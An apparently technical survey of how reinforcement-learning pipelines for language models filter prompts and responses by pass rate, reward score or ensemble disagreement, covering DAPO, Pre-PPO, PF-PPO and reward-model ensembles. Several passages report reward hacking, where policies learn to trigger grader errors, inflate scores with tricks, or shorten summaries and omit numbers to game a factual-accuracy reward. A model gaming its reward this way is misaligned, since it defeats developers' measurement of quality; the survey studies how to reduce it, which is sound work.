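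Bae and colleagues give a more formal argument. They compare the starting policy with the best policy that training could reach under a penalty of strength β for drifting from it, and derive that the KL divergence between the two on a prompt is at least p(1 − p) / (2β²).

However, the proof uses an approximation that requires a large β, while many recent recipes, including DAPO, drop the penalty. The exact distance is log(1 − p + p × e^(1/β)) − p/β. With β = 0.1, it is 4.3 at a pass rate of 50% and 6.7 at 10%, so the policy has more left to learn from the harder prompt. The variance measures how much a prompt can contribute to the next update, not how much the policy could eventually learn from it.

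### What the experiments found

Bae and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 1,100 worked solutions, then ran GRPO on maths problems with 16 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. The table gives the average score on five maths benchmarks. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 20.2%.

| Observed pass rates kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 26.3% |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3% |
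| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9% |

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the 0.3 to 0.7 band raised the average from 39.6% to 41.8%. The paper's headline gain of 12 points on the AMC competition problems is measured against the model before reinforcement learning, and the gain over plain GRPO was 4.8 points.

Training with the 0.4 to 0.6 band surpassed plain GRPO's best validation reward in less than half as many updates. It saves less compute than that, because the software must sample and discard many groups to fill each batch. With a band this narrow, the extra sampling can make training take longer overall.

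Offline filtering with a 0.2 to 0.8 band helped less than the online version. It scored 26.3% when the starting model measured the difficulty and 28.4% when a stronger model did.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Filters that removed only hard prompts or only easy ones scored between 23.8% and 25.9%, all below plain GRPO. One of them removed only the prompts with no correct responses and scored 24.9%, although such prompts should have little effect. They have some effect here because the reward also included points for format and language, which determine all the advantages when every response is wrong.

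The evidence for dynamic sampling is also mixed. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, adding their changes to GRPO one at a time. Dynamic sampling came last and gave the largest single gain, raising the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that, with groups of eight responses, dynamic sampling took more computation and did not improve accuracy. It attributes the lack of improvement to the filter removing correct responses and leaving worse ones to compare. DAPO's published rule keeps or drops whole groups, so that study may have implemented it differently.

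Dropping easy prompts as well helps some training methods. Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, split each group into its highest-reward responses and the rest, and train the policy to make the first set more probable relative to the second. They keep a prompt if the first set is more than 0% and at most 50% of the group, and permanently drop the prompt if that share exceeds 80%. With Qwen3-4B and groups of eight, the 50% limit raised the average on six maths benchmarks to 63.0%, from 58.9% when they excluded only groups with almost no variation. The same limit did not help DAPO, which scored 61.5% with it and 61.8% without. Zhang and Stratos suggest that their method depends more than DAPO on explicit contrasts, which are weak when nearly every response is right.

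The retirement rule risks dropping hard prompts too early. A prompt with a true pass rate of 60% has an 11% chance of producing at least seven correct responses out of eight, which is enough to retire it. Another problem is that the published algorithm counts the responses with the group's highest reward, whatever that reward is. A wrong answer in the required format earns 0.1, so if all eight responses are wrong but properly formatted, the ratio is 1 and the prompt counts as mastered. The actual code may handle this case separately.

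### Hard prompts and the size of the sample

A fixed group size makes DAPO's filter drop many hard prompts that the policy can sometimes solve. If the true pass rate is 2%, a group of 16 has a 72% chance of containing no correct response, compared with 27% for a group of 64. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) therefore recommends varying the number of responses sampled per prompt, so that hard prompts can still yield both correct and incorrect responses.

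This works only if the grader almost never accepts a wrong answer. If the policy cannot solve the prompt and the false positive rate is 1%, a group of 64 responses still has a 47% chance of containing an accepted one. If exactly one response is accepted, GRPO gives it an advantage of 7.9.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured how stable difficulty labels are when the checker stays the same. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,023 maths problems and labelled a prompt hard if its observed pass rate was at most 10%. They compared the hard prompts from two independent evaluations of the same model, defining agreement as the number of prompts in both sets divided by the number in either. The predicted agreement was 0.63 with 8 responses per prompt and 0.73 with 16. Reaching 0.80 takes about 40 responses per prompt, and reaching 0.90 is projected to take 242.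 These numbers depend on how many prompts lie near the threshold, so they may not apply to other datasets.

Across five training runs, 218 of the hard prompts earned no reward in at least one run, yet the model solved 116 of them at least once in a later evaluation with 128 responses per prompt. An observed pass rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is impossible. Unstable labels don't necessarily harm training, though. Chakma and colleagues compared two filters that removed 5.0% and 27.6% of the usable training signal, and the resulting models differed by less than one point in accuracy. The experiment was too small to rule out effects of that size.

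### What the filter does with an unreliable grader

More sampling reduces chance variation in the observed pass rate, but it cannot correct the grader's errors. The argument for keeping prompts in a band around one half is about the true pass rate p, but the filter uses the observed pass rate, q = FPR + J × p.

If the policy never solves a prompt and the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers, the observed pass rate q is 0.30, and a 20 to 80% filter keeps the prompt. If the grader accepts half of all answers at random, q is 0.50 however good the policy is, so the prompt looks ideally informative.

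The opposite error, rejecting right answers, makes a solvable prompt look impossible. Suppose the policy is right 60% of the time, but the grader recognizes only 5% of right answers because the reference uses unusual notation. If the grader accepts no wrong answers, the measured pass rate q is 0.03. The table gives the chance that a filter keeps each prompt after sampling 16 responses, assuming the grader's errors are independent.

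| Prompt and grader | p | q | Kept by DAPO's rule | Kept by a 0.25 to 0.75 band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt, exact checker | 0.10 | 0.10 | 81% | 7% |
| Never solved, grader accepts 30% of wrong answers | 0 | 0.30 | 99.7% | 75% |
| Any prompt, coin-flip grader | any | 0.50 | over 99.9% | 98% |
| Solvable prompt, checker misses 95% of right answers | 0.60 | 0.03 | 39% | 0.1% |

The narrower band keeps the unsolvable prompt eleven times as often as the hard prompt with an exact checker. From a pool of 90 such hard prompts and 10 unsolvable ones, the filter would keep on average about six hard prompts and between seven and eight unsolvable ones. The unsolvable prompts, whose rewards are unreliable, would grow from 10% of the pool to about 55% of the batch.

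The variance of the observed reward, q(1 − q), shows what goes wrong. It has two parts:

q(1 − q) = J² × p(1 − p) + variance from the grader's errors

Only the first part comes from the difference between correct and incorrect responses. For a coin-flip grader, the first part is zero even though the total is 0.25, the highest possible. For the earlier grader, which accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the first part is 0.0225 of a total of 0.2275 at p = 0.1, so nine tenths of the apparent signal is noise.

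The problem can get worse during training. Prompts with exact checkers leave the band as the policy learns to solve them, but a prompt with coin-flip rewards stays in it indefinitely, at a pass rate of 0.50. If the grader has an exploitable error, the observed pass rate rises as the policy learns to trigger it, and the filter drops the prompt as too easy only after the policy has learned the exploit.

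False negatives do less damage, because the policy does not learn wrong answers from them. But they make the filter drop useful prompts, so the policy loses the chance to learn a format that the checker accepts, which policies did learn in the arithmetic experiments. Milder errors can also cause a useful prompt to be dropped. Gupta and Joshi report that checkers recognize as few as 35% of right answers to science questions. At that rate, a prompt with a true pass rate of 50% would have an observed pass rate of 17.5%, just below the usual offline threshold.

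The filter can either remove or keep a prompt whose reference answer is wrong. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label *inactive* if the policy never produces that answer and *active* if it sometimes does. An inactive label gives an observed pass rate of zero, so even DAPO's rule removes the prompt. With an active label, the observed pass rate is how often the policy gives the wrong answer, which may lie anywhere in the band.

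Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 800 maths problems without such a filter. Its average score on six maths benchmarks still rose from 24.8% to 36.2% when 90% of the labels were inactive, but fell to 21.7% when 90% were active. A pass-rate filter thus removes inactive wrong labels, which are less harmful, and can leave the more harmful active ones in the data.

Setting a minimum pass rate gives some protection, since it tends to remove unsolved prompts whose false positive rate is below that minimum. This works better with rule-based maths checkers, which rarely accept wrong answers, than with lenient AI judges. *QUBRIC* (2026) trains with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. It keeps prompts with pass rates of 20 to 50% and describes those with very low pass rates as "disproportionately noisy". Training on this band scored 71.2% on the hard prompts of the ArenaHard benchmark,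 compared with 69.9% for a 10 to 30% band and 70.3% for a 40 to 60% band. The 10 to 30% band had less than half as much data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of noise.

### Checking the grader as well as the difficulty

The most direct fix is to check a few responses per prompt with a better grader, such as a person, a stronger judge or a longer test suite. If the policy never solves the prompt, every accepted response checked will be wrong. On a prompt where 90% of accepted responses are right, three or more out of four accepted responses would be wrong only 0.4% of the time.

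The audit must include rejected responses, because the accepted ones alone can make a bad grader look reliable. If the policy solves a prompt 90% of the time and the grader flips a coin, 90% of both the accepted and the rejected responses are correct, so J is zero.

To save money, a developer can audit prompts when they first enter a batch and pool the results for prompts that share a source and checker. A small sample of dropped prompts is also worth auditing. If most rejected responses to a prompt give the same answer, the policy may be making a consistent mistake, or the label or checker may be wrong.

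Some published recipes do filter prompts by how reliable their reward is. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built GURU, a dataset of 92,000 problems. They sampled 16 responses to each candidate problem from a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 16 from a much stronger Qwen3 model. They dropped problems that the weak model passed at least 15 times, that the strong model never passed, or that the weak model passed more often than the strong one. Problems in the last group often had wrong reference answers, which they suspect the weak model had memorized.

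For science questions, where they trusted the data and the grader less, they also required the strong model's pass rate to be at least 0.5 higher. The observed pass rate formula explains why this is a good test. If the grader has the same error rates for both models, the false positive rate cancels:

q(strong) − q(weak) = J × (p(strong) − p(weak))

The difference in true pass rates cannot exceed 1, so apart from sampling error, a gap of 0.5 requires J to be at least 0.5. A prompt with a coin-flip grader would show such a gap only 0.35% of the time, but would satisfy the other rules about 57% of the time.

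The test fails if the stronger model fools the grader more easily than the weaker one does, as happens with some AI judges. It can also discard most of the prompts. Cheng and colleagues kept only 3,600 of 31,700 science questions. Dropping every problem that the strong model never solves removes many wrong labels, but it also removes sound problems that are too hard for that model.

The training comparison covers only training on maths and does not separate reward reliability from prompt difficulty. Filtering raised the AIME 2024 score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of simple coding problems, from 82.3% to 73.1%.

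Another option is to correct the label and keep the prompt. Yang and colleagues track the policy's most common answer to each problem. If that answer becomes steadily more frequent and stays the same over several passes through the data, it replaces the reference answer. With half the labels wrong and active, this method raised the average maths score from 35.5% to 41.9%. With 90% wrong, the average reached only 25.1%, barely above the untrained model. The method relies on the most common answer being right, which is least likely on the hardest prompts.

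Developers can also filter individual responses. DAPO's first change to GRPO was to ignore responses that hit the length limit, since the checker would otherwise penalize sound but unfinished reasoning. This alone raised the AIME score from 30 to 36. Yu and colleagues also prevented many checker errors by rewriting problems to have integer answers. For example, they changed a problem with the answer 11 − 2√6 to ask for the sum of the answer's three integers, which is 19.

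*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a subtler kind of false positive, a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. In a sample of responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an AI judge found flawed reasoning in 26% of those with correct answers. The paper's filter scores each reasoning step with a separate reward model and drops correct responses whose steps score poorly, while keeping the numbers of correct and incorrect responses as balanced as possible. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the correct responses removed 66% of the flawed ones, whereas dropping a random half would have removed about 50%. Training with the filter raised the average on five maths benchmarks from 49.9% to 51.7%, while adding the step scores directly to the reward instead lowered it to 47.3%.

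## Dropping prompts or responses by reward score: Pre-PPO and policy filtration

Pass-rate filters need a grader that accepts or rejects each response. A reward model gives a continuous score instead, and some developers use that score to judge whether it is reliable. Pre-PPO and PF-PPO both do this, but with almost opposite assumptions. Pre-PPO drops prompts on which the policy scores high, because its developers found that many high scores were undeserved. PF-PPO favours the highest-scoring response to each prompt and drops most responses with middling scores.

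Both methods use proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm GRPO is based on. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and bases a response's advantage on how far its reward exceeds that prediction, whereas GRPO compares the reward with the group's average.

### Five million prompts that did not help

Pre-PPO began with a failed experiment at ByteDance, which Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They had one million training prompts and collected five million more, mainly on maths, code, instruction following and creative writing. With all six million, a model of about 25 billion parameters reached an overall test score of 37.7, the same as with the original million. The score peaked around step 3,500 and then declined.

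The reward came from a checker where one existed, such as unit tests for code. Otherwise it came from a generative reward model, a language model trained to compare two responses. It scored the policy's response against a reference from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. In maths and other reasoning tasks, the reference was the known answer. Creative writing has no such answer, so an ordinary reward model picked the reference from several responses the policy had written before reinforcement learning.

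The graders differed in how long training on them kept improving the test scores:

| Grader | Test scores improved until |
|---|---|
| Checker | The end of training |
| Generative reward model with a known answer | About step 2,800 |
| Generative reward model with a selected response | About step 2,100 |

About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, meaning the grader preferred the policy's response to the reference. Shen and colleagues read these responses and found that many were worse than the reference and contained patterns that inflated the score. They found more frequent and severe reward hacking at higher scores but give no counts, so it is unclear how often a high score was wrong.

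### Keeping the lowest-scoring tenth

Shen and colleagues therefore kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, about 500,000, after normalizing the scores within each domain. Without normalization, a single cutoff would have selected mostly from domains where scores are typically low. They added the selected prompts to the original million and trained again. About 90% of the new prompts had scored above 0.5, so the selected prompts are roughly those on which the policy had not beaten the reference.

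They also changed the order of training, starting with code alone because unit tests are the hardest grader to exploit. They then added maths prompts gradually before moving to the full mixture. This lets the policy learn from reliable rewards before it is exposed to the weaker grader's errors. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from Amazon, follows the same principle by putting maths and code first and the stage that uses a preference-based reward model last.

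The table gives overall scores on an easier and a harder test set. The developers chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on the easier set, so the harder set is the fairer test, although the two sets share some prompts.

| Model | Test set | Original prompts | Pre-PPO | Pre-PPO, code and maths first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion parameters | Easier | 37.7 | | 38.8 |
| 25 billion parameters | Harder | 23.9 | | 25.1 |
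| 150 billion parameters | Easier | 49.7 | | 50.8 |
| 150 billion parameters | Harder | 34.0 | 35.1 | 35.4 |

Most of the larger model's gain came from selecting prompts, even though the selection used the smaller model's scores. The new order mainly helped with code and science. In a human evaluation, the larger model's overall score rose from 64.4 to 67.6 (p = 0.01), but of the five skills tested, only science and maths improved clearly.

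Adding 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made the results noticeably worse. This fits the diagnosis, but the published ablations include no run with a random 10% of the new prompts, so they cannot separate the effect of selecting low-scoring prompts from the effect of adding a modest amount of new data.

Another ablation suggests that the diagnosis does not apply to every domain. When Shen and colleagues put back the high-scoring maths and logic prompts that the filter had removed, performance improved marginally. The grader had a known answer for those prompts, so a high score was more likely to mean that the policy's answer was correct. High-scoring prompts seem to have been harmful mainly in tasks such as creative writing and role-play.

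On those tasks, the generative reward model gave high scores to prompts whose responses differed greatly. It barely distinguished between responses with similar wording, while graders with a known answer or a test did. Under the new recipe, the policy's creative writing also kept more of its variety during training.

### PF-PPO: filtering responses by rank

PF-PPO dates from 2024. Its main experiments train a code model on a learned reward, whereas developers now usually score code by running tests. The method started from an observation about where reward models are reliable. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) sampled ten responses to each of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, grouped responses with similar rewards, and calculated the share of correct programs in each group. Over ten repetitions, this share was stable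 for high and low rewards but varied for moderate ones.

Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfectly calibrated reward model. In groups of 100 responses at the same reward level, the observed share of correct responses has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points if half of the responses at that level are correct, but only 2.2 points if 95% are. Moderate rewards are still less useful for training, because they are weak evidence of whether a particular response is correct.

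For each prompt, PF-PPO samples several responses, ranks them by reward, and selects responses for training with a fixed probability for each rank. To compare selection rules before training, Zhang and colleagues measure how well the reward predicts the true score among the selected responses. They group responses with similar rewards, fit a straight line through the groups' averages, and calculate

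R² = 1 − Σ(s − ŝ)² / Σ(s − s̄)²

Here s is a group's average true score, ŝ is the line's prediction of that score, and s̄ is the mean over all groups. An R² of 1 means the rewards predict the group averages perfectly.

They then trained DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter code model with five responses per prompt. The last three columns give first-attempt accuracy on HumanEval, MBPP and 160 LeetCode contest problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 74.2%, 70.8% and 15.2%.

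| Selection rule | Probabilities from best to worst | R² | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Uses all five | 0.886 | 80.2% | 75.0% | 29.8% |
| Best only | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.454 | 75.8% | 71.7% | 16.8% |
| Best and random | 1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 | 0.922 | 82.9% | 75.9% | 33.0% |
| Best and worst | 1/2, 0, 0, 0, 1/2 | 0.952 | 82.4% | 76.2% | 30.4% |

Training on the best response alone barely improved the model, which suggests that PPO also needs bad responses for contrast. The other two rules beat the unfiltered version while updating the policy on only two of every five responses on average. But the largest margin, on LeetCode, is only about five problems, and Zhang and colleagues used the evaluation set to pick the best checkpoint.

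The comparison also included reward thresholds, and weights proportional to the absolute reward raised to a power, with rewards on a scale from −1 to 1. With the third power, the model scored 81.9% on HumanEval and 76.5% on MBPP. Across all 11 strategies, the rank correlation between R² and accuracy is about 0.65 for HumanEval and 0.8 for MBPP. The paper gives two values of R² for the best-and-random rule, 0.922 and 0.841, so one input to these correlations is uncertain. With the lower value, this rule would have a lower R² than no filter, even though it has the highest HumanEval score.

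### What a higher R² means

A rule can raise R² without selecting more accurate rewards. Suppose that the true score equals the reward plus random noise with a variance of 1/3, and that rewards are spread evenly from −1 to 1, which also gives them a variance of 1/3. Then

R² = reward variance / (reward variance + noise variance) = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3) = 0.5

Keeping only responses with rewards of −1 and 1 raises the reward variance to 1 and R² to 0.75. Keeping only those with positive rewards lowers the variance to 1/12 and R² to 0.2. The noise is the same in all three cases. In the table, too, the best-and-worst rule has the highest R² and the best-only rule the lowest.

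PF-PPO may therefore work partly by giving the policy a stronger contrast between good and bad responses. An experiment on Chinese school maths problems supports this. PF-PPO raised accuracy on one benchmark, Ape210K, from 82.1% to 83.8% even when the reward was an exact comparison with the known answer, which has no unreliable middle range. However, the baseline drew only one response per prompt, so some of the gain may come from PF-PPO sampling several.

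PF-PPO's benefit for code did not appear when Zhang and colleagues trained a ByteDance model on many tasks at once. PF-PPO improved logic by 2.3 points and instruction following by 1.7, but lowered code by 0.2.

### When to trust a high score

Each assumption suits a different kind of error. If the reward is true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow a normal distribution, expected quality rises steadily with the reward. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses are then the pair the grader is most likely to have ranked correctly, as PF-PPO assumes.

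Now suppose that 2% of responses contain a trick that raises their reward by three standard deviations. The trick then appears in 11% of responses that score more than one standard deviation above the ordinary mean, and in 88% of those that score more than three standard deviations above it. In this case the highest rewards are the least trustworthy, as Pre-PPO assumes.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy from the first situation to the second by making the trick more common. PF-PPO would speed this up, since it gives half its weight to the top-ranked response. Zhang and colleagues saw no such breakdown. With the best-and-worst rule, R² was 0.952 for the starting policy and 0.946 at the end of a standard PPO run. But they made only five passes over at most a few thousand prompts, while Shen and colleagues trained on millions.

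Errors at the top also matter more as optimization gets stronger. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the best policy under a drift penalty of strength β. This policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales. If the starting policy's rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the probability of getting a response from its top tenth rises from 15% at β = 1 to 63% at β = 0.1.

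The same study tested graders that score responses against a list of criteria written for each prompt. These graders agreed with GPT-4.1, the study's standard of quality, on 66 to 70% of response pairs from a weaker model but only 40 to 49% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so 40% is not necessarily below chance. This result is compatible with PF-PPO's observation, because a high score can reliably indicate a good response even when the grader cannot correctly rank two good responses.

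A low score can also be a reason to drop a prompt. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, drop prompts whose worst response scores low, on the theory that bad prompts produce bad and inconsistent responses. They sampled 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts from real chatbot users and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. They kept a prompt only if the lower-scoring response was above the median in both reward and length, and the reward gap between the two responses was below the median.

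This left 4,538 prompts. The team trained Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimization, which learns from such pairs without a reinforcement learning loop. Training on the remaining prompts gave a win rate of 57.8% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark scored by an AI judge, compared with 48.4% for training on the full pool. The filter also removed every prompt that GPT-4 had declined to answer for safety reasons, which made up 12% of the pool.

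This filter and Pre-PPO treat low scores differently partly because their scores measure different things. Many of the chat prompts were fragments or nonsense, so a low absolute score often meant a broken prompt. Pre-PPO's score is relative to a reference, which would probably also be poor on a broken prompt, keeping the score near 0.5.

### Accuracy on the individual prompt

None of these filters measures whether the grader ranks responses to a given prompt correctly. A low score under Pre-PPO may mean that the prompt is hard, that the reference is unusually good, or that the grader undervalues sound responses. PF-PPO's R² uses true scores but pools them over many prompts. PF-PPO therefore still trains on the response the grader scores highest, even if the grader ranks the responses to that prompt at random.

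Such mistakes also occur at very high and very low rewards. Zhang and colleagues show a program meant to write fractions as decimals, with repeating digits in parentheses. It received a high reward even though it returns "0(.3)" instead of "0.(3)" for 1/3. A correct program for the same problem received a low reward because its code was harder to read.

Best-and-worst selection carries an extra risk under GRPO. If the software drops the middle responses before it calculates advantages, the remaining two always get advantages of +1 and −1, however small the difference between their rewards. Calculating advantages before dropping any responses avoids this.

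Chang and colleagues found that a large gap between the reward scores of preferred and rejected responses can be a poor guide to which prompts to train on. They compared three sets of prompts for their final training stage by scoring each set's preferred and rejected responses with a Skywork reward model. HelpSteer3 had the largest average gap, 6.65 points, compared with 4.18 for HH-RLHF, an older set of short conversations. But when they trained on HelpSteer3 prompts, the reward rose slowly, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They chose HH-RLHF after removing degenerate examples, and the policy's win rate on hard chat prompts rose from 83.1% to 89.1%.

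An audit like the one for pass-rate filters can help a developer decide which scores to exclude, if it samples every domain and score range and is repeated as the policy changes. If the grader is less accurate at the highest scores, the developer can exclude those. If it is less accurate only in the middle, PF-PPO's rule makes sense.

Ye and colleagues' reasoning-step filter uses another sign of reliability, agreement with a second grader. The filter also helped Llama-3.2-3B, although its step reward model was trained on Qwen responses. Adding the step scores to the reward cut average maths accuracy from 23.6% to 15.7%, while using them only to filter correct responses raised it to 25.4%. Filtering incorrect responses by step score as well lowered it to 22.7%.

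## Penalizing uncertain rewards: ensembles and their successors

A developer can also keep every prompt and response but lower the rewards that look doubtful. The usual way to find doubtful rewards is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and check how much their scores for the same response differ. Penalizing disagreement can stop the policy from exploiting a mistake that only one of the models makes. It does much less against a mistake they all make, and under GRPO the penalty has no effect if the models disagree equally about every response to a prompt.

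### The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first study of this idea for language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Overoptimization means that the policy's reward keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls. Tracking that with human raters is expensive, so they borrowed a setup from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for people. Their gold model, with 7 billion parameters, labeled the preferred response in each pair. They trained much smaller reward models on these labels and trained the policy using only the smaller models' scores. They then used the gold model to measure the quality of the policy's responses.

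Human raters often disagree, so in some runs the team flipped 25% of the labels. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data. They differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and in the order of the training examples. The team compared three ways of combining the five scores:

- mean: the average score
- worst case: the lowest score
- uncertainty-weighted: the average score − λ × the variance of the scores

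The worst-case rule works as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. The uncertainty-weighted rule lowers the reward when the models disagree, and λ sets the size of the reduction.

The first test was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The policy writes n responses, and the software keeps the one with the highest reward. With reward models of 44 million parameters and n up to 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimization, but averaging did when the labels were noisy.

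Overoptimization was harder to prevent in PPO training. Both conservative rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty (coefficient 0.01) for drifting from the starting policy. With a single reward model, stopping it took a coefficient of 0.2, and the resulting policy was clearly worse because it could not move far enough to improve.

### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

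Five reward models need about five times the memory and computation of one. To reduce both, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave one model three separate scoring layers and used the lowest of the three scores (*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*). In their test, this did about as well as three full reward models.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, built an ensemble of reward models with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. For all five members together, they trained 1.25% as many parameters as Llama2-7B has. Members trained with ordinary LoRA were too similar, so they added a term to the training objective that pushed the members' matrices apart. This ensemble predicted 72.0% of human preferences correctly,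 compared with 68.5% for one fully trained reward model. In a summarization task, a policy trained on the ensemble's average score still overoptimized, but subtracting a multiple of the scores' standard deviation prevented this.

AdvPO needs only one reward model. It comes from Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. A reward model turns each response into a long vector, e, and its last layer turns that vector into a score. AdvPO estimates the uncertainty of the score as

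U = b × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where M summarizes the vectors in the reward model's training data and b is a constant. U is large when e points in a direction that was rare in that data. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network, but in experiments U did rise as the reward model's scores moved away from those of a gold model.

AdvPO is also less pessimistic than methods that penalize each response separately. Suppose the data leave it unclear whether longer responses are better or worse. Taking the worst case separately for each response lowers a long response's score as if length were bad and a short one's as if length were good, though both cannot be true. AdvPO instead looks for the single reward function, among those compatible with the data, under which the policy does worst on average.

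AdvPO's summaries beat ordinary PPO's in 75% of comparisons and lost in 18%, as judged by GPT-4 and human labellers. In dialogue, AdvPO won 31% and lost 20%, with the rest tied. Part of the gain comes from another feature of AdvPO, which compares the policy's reward with that of a set of reference responses. On summaries, the full method beat a version without the reference responses 74% of the time.

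### One prompt, three reward models, four responses

The following invented scores illustrate what the rules do. Three reward models score four responses to one prompt, and λ is 0.5.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

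The models' scores differ only for B. B's scores deviate from their mean by −2, −2 and 4, so the variance is (4 + 4 + 16) / 3 = 8 and the penalty is 4. Under GRPO, B's advantage is 1.17 with the mean, 0.51 with the worst-case rule and −0.51 with the uncertainty-weighted rule. Averaging ranks B first, the worst-case rule ranks A first, and the uncertainty-weighted rule makes B less likely. If model 3's high score for B is a mistake, the uncertainty-weighted rule gives the right result.

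The uncertainty-weighted reward for B is 2, lower than any of the three models' scores. The variance does not distinguish between one unusually high score and one unusually low score. It also depends on the scale of the rewards, so a developer has to choose λ to suit that scale. If every model doubled its scores, the means would double but the variances would quadruple, and B would drop from third place to last. The standard deviation, which Zhai and colleagues used, avoids this problem because it would only double.

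Now suppose the models disagree about all four responses:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| D | 1 | 4 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 6 |

Models 1 and 2 rank B first, while model 3 ranks it third. Model 1 ranks A third, and model 2 ranks C last. An ensemble might disagree like this on an unreliable prompt. But for every response, the uncertainty penalty is 3 and the lowest score is also 3 below the mean, so both adjustments cancel under GRPO and B again gets an advantage of 1.17.

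Best-of-n sampling is also unaffected by a penalty that is equal for every response to a prompt, since it only compares those responses with each other. In PPO, the value network can learn to predict lower rewards on such prompts, which cancels the penalty in the advantage. Real ensembles rarely disagree by exactly the same amount on every response, so part of the penalty usually still has an effect.

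### When reward models use different zero points

Two reward models can also agree on every comparison and still give very different scores, because preference data don't determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores. Xu and colleagues argue that this makes an ensemble's variance hard to interpret, since high variance may reflect real uncertainty or only a difference in these constants.

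In the first table, for example, subtracting 6 from all of model 3's scores leaves its preferences between the four responses unchanged, but lowers its score for A to −1 and its score for B to 4. All three models now give B a score of 4, so B has no variance, while A's scores are 5, 5 and −1. The uncertainty-weighted and worst-case rules both give 4 for B and −1 for A, so both now favour B, the response they were supposed to guard against. The mean rule's ranking is unaffected, because every response's average falls by the same 2 points.

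In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this during reward model training by adding a small term that pushes the two scores in each training pair to sum to zero, which gives the models a common zero point. Another option is to subtract each model's average over the group from its scores before comparing models. In the example, this gives A an uncertainty-weighted reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, whatever constant is added to model 3. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by using a model that scores pairs of responses, since the constant cancels in a difference. They use the model's uncertainty to decide which pairs to send to a stronger judge.

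Reward models trained on ratings of single responses do not have this problem, because the rating scale fixes the zero point. Such ratings are less common than preferences.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

An ensemble can only reveal errors on which its members differ. To test how many errors that includes, Eisenstein and colleagues trained five T5 language models from scratch that differed only in random seed. They then made five reward models from each, again with different seeds. All 25 predicted held-out human preferences about equally well. But when two reward models built from different language models each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time.

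This variety improved best-of-n sampling on summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were trained separately from scratch. Most of the benefit came from averaging. The conservative rules were slightly better for small reward models on this task, but averaging was usually at or near the top, and taking the lowest score was worse overall. Penalties did less well here than in the experiments by Coste and colleagues, which used labels from a gold model.

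Reinforcement learning also exploited errors that every ensemble member shared. In a dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of responses in the preference data but roughly half of the trained policy's responses. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy, since this leaves less to get wrong. Training on the ensemble's average produced the same changes as training on its individual members.

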